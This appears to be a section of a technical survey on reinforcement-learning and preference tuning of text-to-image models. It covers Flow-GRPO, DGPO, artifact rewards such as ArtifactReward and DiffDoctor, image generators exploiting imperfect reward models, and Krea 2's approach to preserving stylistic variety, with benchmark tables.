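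*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and says, based on sample pictures, that Flow-GRPO's image quality "degrades seriously". The paper's DeQA scores don't support this, since Flow-GRPO gets 4.01 and the paper's own method gets 4.03.

The claim of little reward hacking is therefore reasonable for average image quality but weaker for physical plausibility, which none of these scores measures separately. The claim also holds only with a well-chosen penalty. People would have to count floating objects in images from both models to find out how often the tuned model draws them.

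### DGPO: the same comparison without added randomness

The method that *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* introduces, DGPO, keeps the group comparison but drops the random steps. The model generates images with its ordinary deterministic sampler. The program computes the same advantages as in GRPO, then puts images with a positive advantage into a good group and the rest into a bad group. The loss extends Diffusion-DPO from pairs to groups:

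$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-k\Bigl[\sum_{i\in\text{good}}\lvert A_i\rvert\,d(x_i) - \sum_{i\in\text{bad}}\lvert A_i\rvert\,d(x_i)\Bigr]\right)\right]$$

As before, $d(x)$ is the tuned model's denoising error on an image minus the frozen model's. In the giraffe example, the two correct images each have a weight of 0.90, and the incorrect ones have weights of 0.30 and 1.51. The weights in each group add up to 1.81. Advantages always balance this way, so the sum $Z(c)$ cancels, as it does for a pair in Diffusion-DPO.

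DGPO scored 0.97 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. Attribute binding, Flow-GRPO's weakest category, rose from 0.86 to 0.91. Text accuracy reached 0.96, and the quality scores on DrawBench were slightly higher than Flow-GRPO's in all three experiments. Training time changed more, falling by a factor of about 20 overall and nearly 30 on GenEval. Each update uses one noise level instead of a series of denoising steps, and the deterministic sampler makes better images in the same number of steps. In a direct test on text rendering, DGPO learned faster and reached a higher score with images from the deterministic sampler than with images from a randomised one.

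A model trained on images made in only 10 steps can learn to copy their blur. DGPO avoids this by skipping the lowest noise levels during training, where the network would learn fine detail. Without this precaution, text accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the pictures became visibly worse.

*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) found a similar contrast when it retrained two other fast methods, DiffusionNFT and AWM, on the text reward. They reached text accuracies of 0.96 and 0.97, but their DeQA scores fell from 4.08 to 3.01 and 2.83, and their ImageReward scores fell from 0.82 to below −0.8. The paper's own method also reached 0.97, with a DeQA score of 3.90 and an ImageReward of 0.44. All three had higher text accuracy than Flow-GRPO, which reached 0.92 but kept both quality scores at or near the base model's level.

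### Credit for single steps

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage. If the model starts to draw a blue cup and later turns it red, as requested, the early mistake earns as much credit as the correction. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, instead estimate the finished image after each step and score the estimate. A step then earns the difference it makes:

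$$g_t = r_{t-1} - r_t$$

The index $t$ counts down to the finished image, so $r_{t-1}$ is the score after the step and $r_t$ is the score before it. The differences for one image add up to its total improvement, so the overall goal is unchanged. Early steps produced the largest changes in PickScore, which is consistent with their role in setting the layout. Savani and colleagues report that this method learns faster and reaches a higher final reward than Flow-GRPO.

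Khan and colleagues also score single steps, but with a reward model, DeFlowCritic, that takes the noisy latent directly as input. They generated about 5,000 reference images with GPT-Image-1.5, checked them by hand, and paired each with one correct caption and several altered ones. A caption with one of its two colours wrong had a target score of 0.75, and a caption with every object wrong had a target score of 0. They trained DeFlowCritic to predict these scores.

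### Adding a reward for beauty

Khan and colleagues compared DeFlowCritic with simpler rewards in a version of Flow-GRPO made faster by omitting the KL penalty and classifier-free guidance during training. The table gives scores on GenEval 2 prompts.

| Training | GenEval 2 | Aesthetic | HPSv3 | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.1 | 5.51 | 6.66 | – |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | 23.4 | 5.41 | 7.13 | 1 |
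| Fast version, GenEval reward | 22.7 | 5.17 | 4.45 | 0.1 |
| Fast version, GenEval and aesthetic rewards | 12.5 | 6.91 | 6.89 | 0.12 |
| Fast version, DeFlowCritic | 21.4 | 5.66 | 8.07 | 0.1 |

The fast version kept most of the improvement in adherence but sharply lowered HPSv3. Adding the LAION aesthetic predictor as a second reward raised the aesthetic score by far the most, but it pushed prompt adherence well below the base model's because the predictor scores images without using the prompt. DeFlowCritic scored two points lower on adherence than full Flow-GRPO but achieved the best HPSv3 score. Its training data contained no ratings of beauty, but it scored images that resembled its clean reference pictures higher than equally correct images from the base model.

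Training a single model on several rewards can improve counting, spelling and general appeal together. *V-GRPO* trained one model in several stages on a mixture of rewards. It scored 0.91 on both GenEval and text accuracy, and its ImageReward of 1.52 was higher than that of any of the three separate Flow-GRPO models. Its GenEval score was a few points lower than that of a model trained for that test alone.

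## ArtifactReward: deformed objects and bodies

Images can still have extra fingers and merged objects after tuning on any of the rewards discussed so far, because none of those rewards measures these deformities directly. Tuning on a general preference score mostly leaves them in place and can add new defects. A reward that penalizes artifacts does reduce them, although a model can exploit that reward too.

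### The main kinds of artifact

*Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes badly drawn body parts, such as a hand with unusually long fingers, from extra or missing ones, such as a third arm. In its validation images, which came from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Midjourney and two versions of DALL-E, hands made up 65 per cent of the badly drawn parts. Extra parts outnumbered missing ones by about three to one.

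In *MagicMirror*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people label about 340,000 images from seven models, including images of objects and animals. An image could have several defects. Of the defective images, 62 per cent showed abnormal human anatomy, and 36 per cent showed things interacting in impossible ways, most often objects that overlapped or merged. Malformed animals and malformed objects each appeared in 14 per cent. The share of images with defects ranged from 37 per cent for FLUX.1-dev to 60 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.

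### Where artifacts come from

Some defects come from cropped training images. Training programs often crop images to a common shape to process them in batches, and *SDXL* (2023) reports that this cropping also appears in generated pictures. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes people without heads or feet, and swords whose hilt and point are both outside the frame. SDXL's developers gave the network the position of each crop as an extra input, so that users can ask for an uncropped picture. NovelAI's developers instead grouped images of similar shape in each batch.

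Compression may be another cause of deformed bodies. It can blur fingers, though it hardly explains extra legs. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL keeps one number for every 48 in the image, and *LaDI-VTON* (2023) links this to lost detail in hands, feet and faces. *oboro* (2025) notes that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use 16-channel autoencoders, which keep one number in 12. But in tests by the *MagicMirror* team, 73 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3's images of people failed, compared with 68 per cent of SDXL's, so a better autoencoder didn't solve the problem.

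The training loss also gives small regions little weight. In an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, a face of 60 by 70 pixels covers 0.4 per cent of the area, and a face of 300 by 350 covers 10 per cent. *DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller faces are more likely to be deformed. *FairHuman* (2025) describes the same contrast between full-body scenes and close-ups, and attributes it to the loss. Compression could explain the contrast equally well, since a small face also gets fewer numbers in the latent.

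Good training images don't prevent extra fingers. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes a diffusion model that drew hands with too many fingers, even though it was trained only on high-quality photographs of hands opening and closing against a white background. The proposed explanation is that real images form separate clusters, while the network's predictions change smoothly from one cluster to the next. The sampler can therefore stop in a gap where no real image lies, for example between two hand poses. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats this explanation as an early hypothesis rather than an established cause.

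*DiffDoctor* argues that diffusion models can already draw correct images, but not reliably. If so, preference tuning should be able to help.

### Rich Human Feedback

Liang and colleagues at Google made an early attempt to reduce artifacts directly. They took the images for their Rich Human Feedback dataset from Pick-a-Pic and had three people click on the faulty spots in each. Each click marked a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. The annotators also rated plausibility, prompt adherence, beauty and overall quality on five-point scales. The researchers trained one network to predict both these ratings and heat maps of the faulty spots.

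Only about 10 per cent of the Pick-a-Pic images were free of artifacts. If such images are paired at random, exactly one is clean in 18 per cent of pairs. Diffusion-DPO therefore had few chances to learn the difference between a clean image and a defective one from the Pick-a-Pic choices. PickScore, which was trained on the same data, had a correlation of 0.01 with the plausibility ratings and 0.35 with the adherence ratings. The test may be a little unfair to PickScore, which is meant to compare images for the same prompt.

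Liang and colleagues used the predicted ratings to select images for fine-tuning Muse, which is a masked transformer rather than a diffusion model. Muse generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. They added the highest-rated image for each prompt to the training set if its predicted plausibility was above a threshold. Six people then compared images from the original and fine-tuned models on 100 new prompts. They rated the fine-tuned model's image more plausible in 52 per cent of comparisons and less plausible in 17 per cent.

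Liang and colleagues also used the heat maps to repair finished images. The program erases the marked region, Muse fills it in several times, and the program keeps the version with the highest predicted plausibility. They show successful repairs but don't report how often the method works.

### Artifacts under every reward

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues tested whether common rewards discourage artifacts. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, which generates an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. They used four rewards in separate runs:

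- HPS, the preference score HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward produced its own bias. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, and its scores collapsed after about 1,200 training steps. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the object in the centre. Under all four rewards, the model drew distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies, such as a person with a bear's head.

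Many of these defects probably existed before the tuning. In the *MagicMirror* tests, 78 per cent of Janus-Pro's images of people failed, compared with 54 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's. Hong and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence that these rewards fail to remove artifacts than that they cause them.

### A test on 202 pairs

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs, each with a clean and a defective image for the same prompt, and checked which image each reward scored higher. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half a correct answer.

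| Reward or score | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor did worse than chance, possibly because elaborate pictures are both more attractive and harder to draw correctly. *MagicMirror* similarly reports that Seedream 3.0's images were richer than FLUX.1-dev's but had more artifacts.

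The detector and ORM failed differently, giving both images the same score in more than 70 per cent of pairs. In GRPO, a tie doesn't penalise the defective image relative to the other, so training on these rewards pushes the model neither towards deformities nor away from them.

The steady DeQA scores in the Flow-GRPO experiments therefore say almost nothing about hands.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang found the same weakness on 4,180 images, most of them from diffusion models. HPSv2 and ImageReward each ranked a clean image above one with a deformed person less than half of the time. ImageReward's better result on the 202 pairs may be due to the matched prompts, which remove differences in subject and setting.

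### How ArtifactReward works

Hong and colleagues built a reward, ArtifactReward, from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They kept the model's weights fixed and searched for a better question to ask it, starting with about 200 example images and the question "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" In each round, a program collects images that the model judges wrongly, and a language model criticises the question and rewrites it based on those errors. The program keeps the versions that make the correct labels most probable.

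One of the resulting prompts asks about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of the answer "no" relative to "yes":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{no}} + p_{\text{yes}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Because the reward is continuous, it can rank two images even when the model would classify both as clean. This matters because Qwen2.5-VL-7B is poor at detecting defects when it has to classify an image as clean or defective. With an ordinary prompt, it found only 36 per cent of the defective images in the *MagicMirror* tests.

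ArtifactReward's accuracy of 80 per cent may be inflated if the test pairs overlap with the examples used to improve its question. Independent work supports the idea that a few hundred examples are enough, at least with a stronger model. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) uses separate prompts for each kind of defect, zooms in on each person, and shows the model labelled examples for comparison. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system outperformed detectors trained on tens of thousands of images, and its score fell by only 9 per cent when it had 200 examples. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score was 38 per cent lower.

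### Realism against beauty

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards and retrained Janus-Pro. The table shows scores for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges the images.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
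| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM and ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Realism rose in every case, and the images matched the prompt as well as before or better. With HPS on the smaller model, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

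Removing artifacts doesn't have to make pictures less attractive. With Grounding DINO, the aesthetic score rose on both models, and with ORM it hardly changed. It clearly dropped only when HPS was among the rewards. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, which suggests that part of the aesthetic gain from HPS came from oversaturation. On the larger model, HPS alone raised the aesthetic score by 0.10 and lowered realism by 0.07. Optimizing for a general preference score can therefore make pictures more striking but less realistic.

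Natural colours and lighting also raise the realism score, so it doesn't measure deformities alone. ArtifactReward's question mentions lighting but not hands or limbs. All these scores also come from a model, so having people count deformed hands before and after tuning would give stronger evidence.

### Evidence from diffusion models

The test on 202 pairs evaluates the rewards, not the generator, so it should largely apply to diffusion models too. The training results are harder to transfer, because Janus-Pro generates images differently and started with more defects. In *DiffDoctor*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested diffusion models directly. They tuned three models on HPSv2 by passing its gradients back into the generator, and compared this with tuning against their own artifact detector.

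That detector gives every pixel a probability of belonging to an artifact. Its training set contains more than a million images, most of them labelled automatically. During tuning, the diffusion model generates images for 3,000 prompts and is trained to lower the artifact probabilities of the pixels the detector flags. The middle columns of the table show the share of images in which the detector found an artifact. The last column shows how often 24 people, when asked about artifacts, chose the DiffDoctor-tuned model's image over the untuned model's.

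| Model | Untuned | Tuned on HPSv2 | Tuned with DiffDoctor | Human choices for DiffDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 83% | 81% | 22% | 64% |
| SDXL | 55% | 81% | 28% | 68% |
| Kolors | 65% | 60% | 29% | 61% |

HPSv2 left artifacts about as common as before on FLUX.1 and Kolors and made them much more common on SDXL. This agrees with the central finding from Janus-Pro that a preference reward doesn't reliably remove deformities.

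DiffDoctor's figures are partly circular because the same detector supplied the training signal and the final count, but the human choices offer a check. If people always chose the image without artifacts when the detector found them in only one of the two images, and otherwise split evenly, they would have favoured DiffDoctor in about 80 per cent of comparisons on FLUX.1, 64 per cent on SDXL and 68 per cent on Kolors. They actually favoured it about that often on SDXL, somewhat less often on Kolors and much less often on FLUX.1. The detector's counts probably overstate the improvement on FLUX.1, but people noticed an improvement on all three models. They had no clear preference when asked about general quality.

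Preference rewards can also create defects unrelated to anatomy. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) tuned FLUX.1-dev with several reinforcement learning methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. A vision-language model rated the images from 0 to 5 for harsh sharpening, irrelevant details and grid patterns. The average rose from 0.66 before tuning to 2.04 with DanceGRPO and 2.21 with MixGRPO, two methods related to Flow-GRPO.

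Tan and colleagues give two reasons. First, DanceGRPO starts all images in a group from the same noise, so they share a layout and differ mainly in small details. The model can therefore learn only about those details from the reward. Second, the model learns to reproduce the random disturbances in the steps that happened to score well, which makes its predictions less consistent from one step to the next.

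Common safeguards helped little with DanceGRPO. A KL penalty lowered the artifact score from 2.04 to 1.65 but also limited the preference scores, while stopping early raised the artifact score to 2.39. Tan and colleagues' method, which alternates between shared and separate starting noise and penalises inconsistent predictions, lowered it to 1.26, still almost twice the untuned model's score.

### Exploiting an artifact reward

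A dedicated artifact reward also only approximates human judgment. *DiffDoctor* gives the clearest example of how it can fail. A detector trained only on marks like those in Rich Human Feedback flagged almost every face and limb, because nearly all the hands in the older images it was trained on were deformed. A diffusion model tuned against this detector gained little by drawing better hands, so it learned to produce blur instead, and its ImageReward score fell from 1.18 to about −0.9.

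Adding real photographs and correctly drawn hands to the detector's training data prevented this collapse. But even with the better detector, the model began to draw overly smooth patterns after ten rounds of tuning, and its ImageReward score fell to 0.90. The score stayed at 1.18 when the researchers added the ordinary training loss on real images.

A model could also avoid difficult subjects, as some generators in the *MagicMirror* tests did by hiding hands or leaving out the requested subject. The team therefore named the subject explicitly in the prompts and counted images without it as failures. A reward for clean images needs a similar check. ArtifactReward doesn't take the prompt as input, so a picture of an empty wall could score very well. Hong and colleagues always combined it with another reward, and their results show no sign of the model drifting toward such images. A subtler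 risk is that the model keeps to safe, common poses, which the *MagicMirror* team suggests is why FLUX.1-dev has a low artifact rate.

The reward also has to detect the right defects. *PortraitGen* (2026) describes an earlier method, RealGen, that rewards images that detectors of AI-generated pictures rate as real. RealGen made skin look less oily but struggled with structural distortions.

Some methods use a detector without training the model to maximise its score. Wang, Zhang and Zhang ran their detector on SDXL's images and added labels such as "weird hand" to the captions of the defective ones. They fine-tuned SDXL with these captions, then used the same labels as negative prompts, which steer generation away from what they describe. SDXL then drew fewer deformed people. *DIAMOND* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged. At each sampling step, it estimates the finished image, runs a detector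 on the estimate and shifts the latent away from the predicted artifacts.

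## Krea 2: tuning for beauty and the loss of variety

Tuning corrects weak aesthetics more easily than any other failure. But tuning for beauty also tends to narrow the styles a model uses by default, and some tuned models still produce polished pictures when the prompt asks for ugly or unsettling ones. Krea aimed to avoid this narrowing with Krea 2, and its June 2026 technical report explains how the company chose its images, annotators and rewards.

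### Why dull pictures are easy to fix

A base model produces many flatly lit, badly framed pictures, but it sometimes produces attractive ones because it has also learned from well-lit, carefully framed photographs. Suppose one in ten of its images for a prompt is attractive. If attractive images score 1, the others score 0 and $\beta$ is 0.2, as in the earlier example, ideal tuning would raise that share to 94 per cent.

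Beauty is probably also easier to learn from examples than the right number of fingers. Light and colour cover the whole image, so they affect much more of the training error than a finger. And almost any two images differ in attractiveness, so most preference pairs carry some information about it.

Meta's *Emu* (2023) showed that tuning for beauty takes few images. Meta's researchers pretrained a latent diffusion model on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on a few thousand very attractive ones they had selected by hand. People preferred the tuned model's images to the pretrained model's in 82.9 per cent of comparisons. When asked about visual appeal, they preferred Emu to SDXL in 68.4 per cent of comparisons on a public set of prompts and 71.3 per cent on Meta's own set. The comparison with the pretrained model is better evidence of the tuning's effect, since Emu and SDXL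 differ in many other ways.

Training SDXL to copy the winning images from Pick-a-Pic made it worse because those images were worse than its own. Meta avoided that problem by choosing much better images. Meta's paper reports that the tuned model could still depict as wide a range of things as before, but that doesn't show how many different styles it would use for a prompt that doesn't specify one.

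### The "AI look"

By 2025, many tuned models produced images with a similar appearance, which Krea called the "AI look". Drew Breunig's *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes these images as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. It quotes Krea, which argued that developers had focused on measurable skills such as prompt adherence and relied on the same few aesthetic scores.

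One of these scores comes from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which many developers use to select training images. Krea found that it favoured images of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), an independent audit, also found that the predictor disproportionately kept images whose captions mentioned women. Among about 330,000 artworks, the predictor gave the highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. Filtering training images with it can therefore narrow a model's style before preference tuning begins.

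Before Krea 2, Krea tried to avoid this look with FLUX.1 Krea, the downloadable version of its earlier model Krea 1. Krea released it in 2025 and built it on an untuned model from Black Forest Labs. A paraphrase of Krea's account, *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, says the untuned model could make images ranging from raw to beautiful, but wasn't biased enough towards beautiful ones to make them reliably. Krea tuned the model towards its own taste. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company calls the result "opinionated" and reports that people liked it about as much as its commercial model FLUX1.1 [pro].

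### How averaging narrows style

Krea also blamed merging many people's tastes into one signal. In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. The following table adds a third picture, a softly lit portrait, and made-up scores for each user.

| Picture | Fashion lover | Drawing lover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
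| Minimalist drawing | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Softly lit portrait | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fashion lover would choose the portrait over the fashion photograph 27 per cent of the time, and the drawing lover 88 per cent of the time. If each makes half of the choices, the portrait beats the photograph 57 per cent of the time. It does equally well against the drawing, so a reward model fitted to the combined choices scores the portrait about 0.3 points above the other two images.

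Tuning then magnifies this small lead. With $\beta = 0.1$, the portrait becomes about 20 times more likely relative to each of the other pictures:

$$e^{0.3/0.1} \approx 20$$

If the base model produced all three equally often, the ideal tuned model would produce the portrait 91 per cent of the time, although the portrait is nobody's favourite. The same process made variety collapse when Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty.

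Data cleaning can add to the effect. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that HPSv3's annotators had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time, and that its developers kept only pairs with more than 95 per cent confidence in the annotators' agreement. This filter removes careless answers, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ. About 89 per cent of the annotators were aged 18 to 40.

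Krea concluded that large and varied data help with text, anatomy and prompt adherence, where there is a correct answer, but for beauty it preferred labels from people who share a clear artistic direction. This avoids a bland compromise, but it replaces the average taste with the developer's own.

### How Krea trained Krea 2

Krea (2026) introduced Krea 2 in May, complaining that most image models return something "polished, safe, and nice". The table summarises the training stages that Lee and colleagues describe.

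| Stage | What Krea did | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Kept unusual styles but removed duplicates, poorly captioned images and AI-generated images | Cover many styles and subjects |
| Midtraining | Chose sources for each visual domain and kept rare subjects | Raise image quality without losing coverage |
| Supervised tuning | Trained on a small, hand-picked set | Improve beauty and reduce harsh saturation and texture faults |
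| Preference pairs | Used many synthetic pairs, then pairs labelled by its own annotators | Refine the model, then correct its particular weaknesses |
| Reinforcement learning | Combined four kinds of reward | Improve beauty, prompt adherence, written text and body structure |

In a talk summarised as AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), Sangwu Lee says Krea filtered its pretraining images so lightly because a quality filter may reject a look that someone wants, such as that of a picture on an old television screen. Lee says Krea excluded AI-generated images at this stage because, although they quickly make a model's output attractive, the model also picks up the look of the generator that made them.

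Incomplete captions can create a default style too. Lee describes photographs of framed paintings whose captions mention only what the painting shows. When asked for a painting, a model trained on them may show one hanging on a white wall. Krea couldn't get its captioning model to mention the wall reliably, so it removed many of these images or used them less often.

For supervised tuning, Krea trained separate models on different visual domains and then merged their weights into one general model. Merging helped less in later stages because the improvements began to conflict. Lee and colleagues hope to replace merging with a method that uses several specialised models to train a single one.

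Preference tuning came next. Most of the synthetic pairs included at least one image from the model in training, which helps because the comparison then includes pictures the model makes. People who knew the model's strengths and quirks provided the later human labels. Lee and colleagues found that the model became less likely to produce either image of a pair, a problem Fu and colleagues had studied in Diffusion-DPO. This eventually caused fine-grained artifacts in Krea's models, and the company added a term to the loss and changed the DPO formula to reduce the problem.

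Krea used a score for general beauty as the main reward in reinforcement learning. A judge model assessed prompt adherence by checking separate requirements derived from each prompt. Training on beauty and adherence alone produced images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General-purpose judges often missed these faults, so Krea trained a separate reward model to detect them. Hong and colleagues likewise found that common rewards hardly penalise deformities.

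None of these four rewards measures variety. Krea added a reward for variety only when training its prompt expander, a language model that turns a short prompt into a detailed one. The expander tended to settle on one safe "house style" that scored well. Krea therefore used the vision network DINOv3 to compare the images generated for the same prompt, and rewarded the expander when they differed. When the engineers gradually reduced the weight of this reward, variety soon collapsed, so they kept the reward throughout training.

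All this is the developer's own account, and Lee and colleagues give no measurements of variety before and after each stage. Lee's talk offers only an example, in which four Krea 2 images for the prompt "burning skull" look very different from one another, while four from an OpenAI model all show similar orange skulls. Krea 2 was among the ten highest-rated models on Artificial Analysis at the time of the report, which shows that its images are popular. But voters there compare single images, so they can't tell how much a model repeats itself.

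### Separate faults instead of one preference

Developers can also avoid a single average by recording what is good and bad about each picture. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, worked with painting experts to define 246 pairs of merits and faults under seven headings, including composition, colour and brushwork. Only some pairs apply to any one painting. For example, a painting with a radial composition has a fault if its centre is unclear, but paintings with other compositions aren't judged on this. The criteria therefore don't push every painting towards the same layout.

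An automated annotator used these criteria to label 10,277 paintings. Meng and colleagues first fine-tuned a helper model on the paintings, with their merits and faults added to the prompts. They then trained the final model with Complex Preference Optimization (CPO), an extension of Diffusion-DPO. For each noisy painting, the helper makes two predictions, one steered towards the merits and one towards the faults. Training moves the final model's prediction towards the first and away from the second. The final model's prompts describe only the content, so users don't have to list the merits they want.

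Images from FLUX had an average of 5.12 faults under these criteria. Ordinary DPO reduced this to 4.40, and CPO reduced it to 3.78, a 26 per cent drop from the original. CPO's training used the same criteria, so its lead shows that detailed labels can teach a model those criteria, but not that people in general would prefer the paintings or that the model uses a wider range of styles.

### Habits that come with a correction

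A model can pick up a style while learning to correct something else. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in self-distillation, which uses written corrections instead of preference pairs. If the prompt asks for four brown monkeys and the model draws three, a vision-language model, the critic, writes a more explicit prompt. A copy of the image model, the teacher, receives this new prompt. The model in training receives the original prompt and learns to match the teacher's predictions.

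But the critic also rewrites the rest of the scene. In the monkey example, it adds a mossy log and golden sunset light. The critics in these experiments added an unrequested setting or lighting in 59 to 74 per cent of their revisions. The model then learns to add such details when the prompt doesn't mention them.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues told the critic to include sunset light in every revision. Over five rounds of training, the share of sunset images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 2.2 to more than 80 per cent. Without this artificial instruction, the critic still caused a milder version of the problem, with scenery replacing plain backgrounds.

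Their remedy, Hindsight Twins, uses two versions of the critic's prompt that differ only in the error. One describes four monkeys on the log at sunset, and the other describes three. The model learns from the difference between the teacher's predictions for the two:

$$v^* = v(c) + \lambda\,w_t\,\bigl[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\bigr]$$

Here $c$ is the user's prompt, $r$ is the correct version and $\tilde r$ is the version with the error. The weight $w_t$ is larger at high noise levels, where the layout forms, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Both versions contain the sunset, so its effect largely cancels. The share of sunset images stayed below 4 per cent, and the model's whole-prompt GenEval 2 score rose by 11.1 points. The gain was 11.4 points on Qwen-Image-2512 but only 1.9 on a small FLUX.2 model.

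The same reasoning supports BiComp's edited pairs, which give a model little opportunity to learn an unrelated background.

### Prompts for unattractive pictures

A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else. To test whether they can, Guo and colleagues took 300 captions from COCO and had a language model add two to four qualities that people usually consider bad, such as poor lighting, blurred detail or a negative emotion. Each generator made one image from the original caption and one from the altered version.

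The table gives average HPSv3 scores, with both images scored against the original caption. HPSv3 gives higher scores to conventionally attractive pictures, so a model's score should fall sharply when it follows the altered prompt.

| Model | Original caption | Altered prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.24 | 9.07 | 3.17 |
| FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP (DanceFlux) | 13.89 | 12.78 | 1.11 |
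| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.08 | 7.71 | 4.37 |
| SDXL | 8.48 | 4.44 | 4.04 |
| Playground 2.5, tuned for beauty | 11.30 | 7.13 | 4.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.71 | 6.54 | 5.17 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 11.48 | 6.55 | 4.93 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.46 | 10.68 | 2.78 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 12.09 | 2.74 | 9.35 |

DanceFlux largely did not follow the requests. The images it made when asked for unattractive ones scored higher on HPSv3 than FLUX.1-dev's ordinary images. HPSv3 is related to the score that DanceFlux was trained on, which may exaggerate this result, but a separate judge that rated each requested quality also found a smaller change in DanceFlux's images than in FLUX.1-dev's. For about 64 per cent of the altered prompts, a vision-language judge found that DanceFlux's image from the altered prompt matched that prompt no better than its image from the original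 caption did.

The other tuned models were less extreme. Playground's score fell about as much as SDXL's, though from a higher level. Tuning on PickScore roughly halved the drop for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but didn't significantly reduce how often the altered prompt produced the better-matching image. Its images still changed in the requested direction, but by less. Tuning on GenEval's checks made little difference.

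FLUX.1 Krea followed the altered prompts better than FLUX.1-dev, which is some independent support for Krea's approach. But the two models had different starting points, and FLUX.1-dev may already have had some tuning for beauty. So the difference could come from lighter tuning as well as Krea's choice of annotators.

### Why the rewards override the prompt

Guo and colleagues also gave the reward models both images with the altered prompt. HPSv3 scored the better-matching image higher in only 38 per cent of cases, worse than chance, while HPSv2.1 did so in 57 per cent and PickScore in 85 per cent. CLIP and BLIP, which had no preference training, did so in 91 and 97 per cent, so the prompts were not too difficult for networks of this kind. The correct answers came from a large vision-language model that agreed well with human ratings.

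Requests for unhappy faces caused similar problems. The researchers edited pictures of happy people to look angry, afraid or sad, while trying to change nothing else. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one in only 19 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent for BLIP. In a separate test with 30 prompts for each emotion, the researchers used BLIP to score how clearly generated faces showed the requested expression. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry ones, while FLUX.1-dev scored about 0.5 for both.

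Real photographs also scored badly. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain, then generated a clean version of each scene. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average. This comparison is less controlled than the one with edited faces, because the photograph and the generated image can differ in many ways besides the effect.

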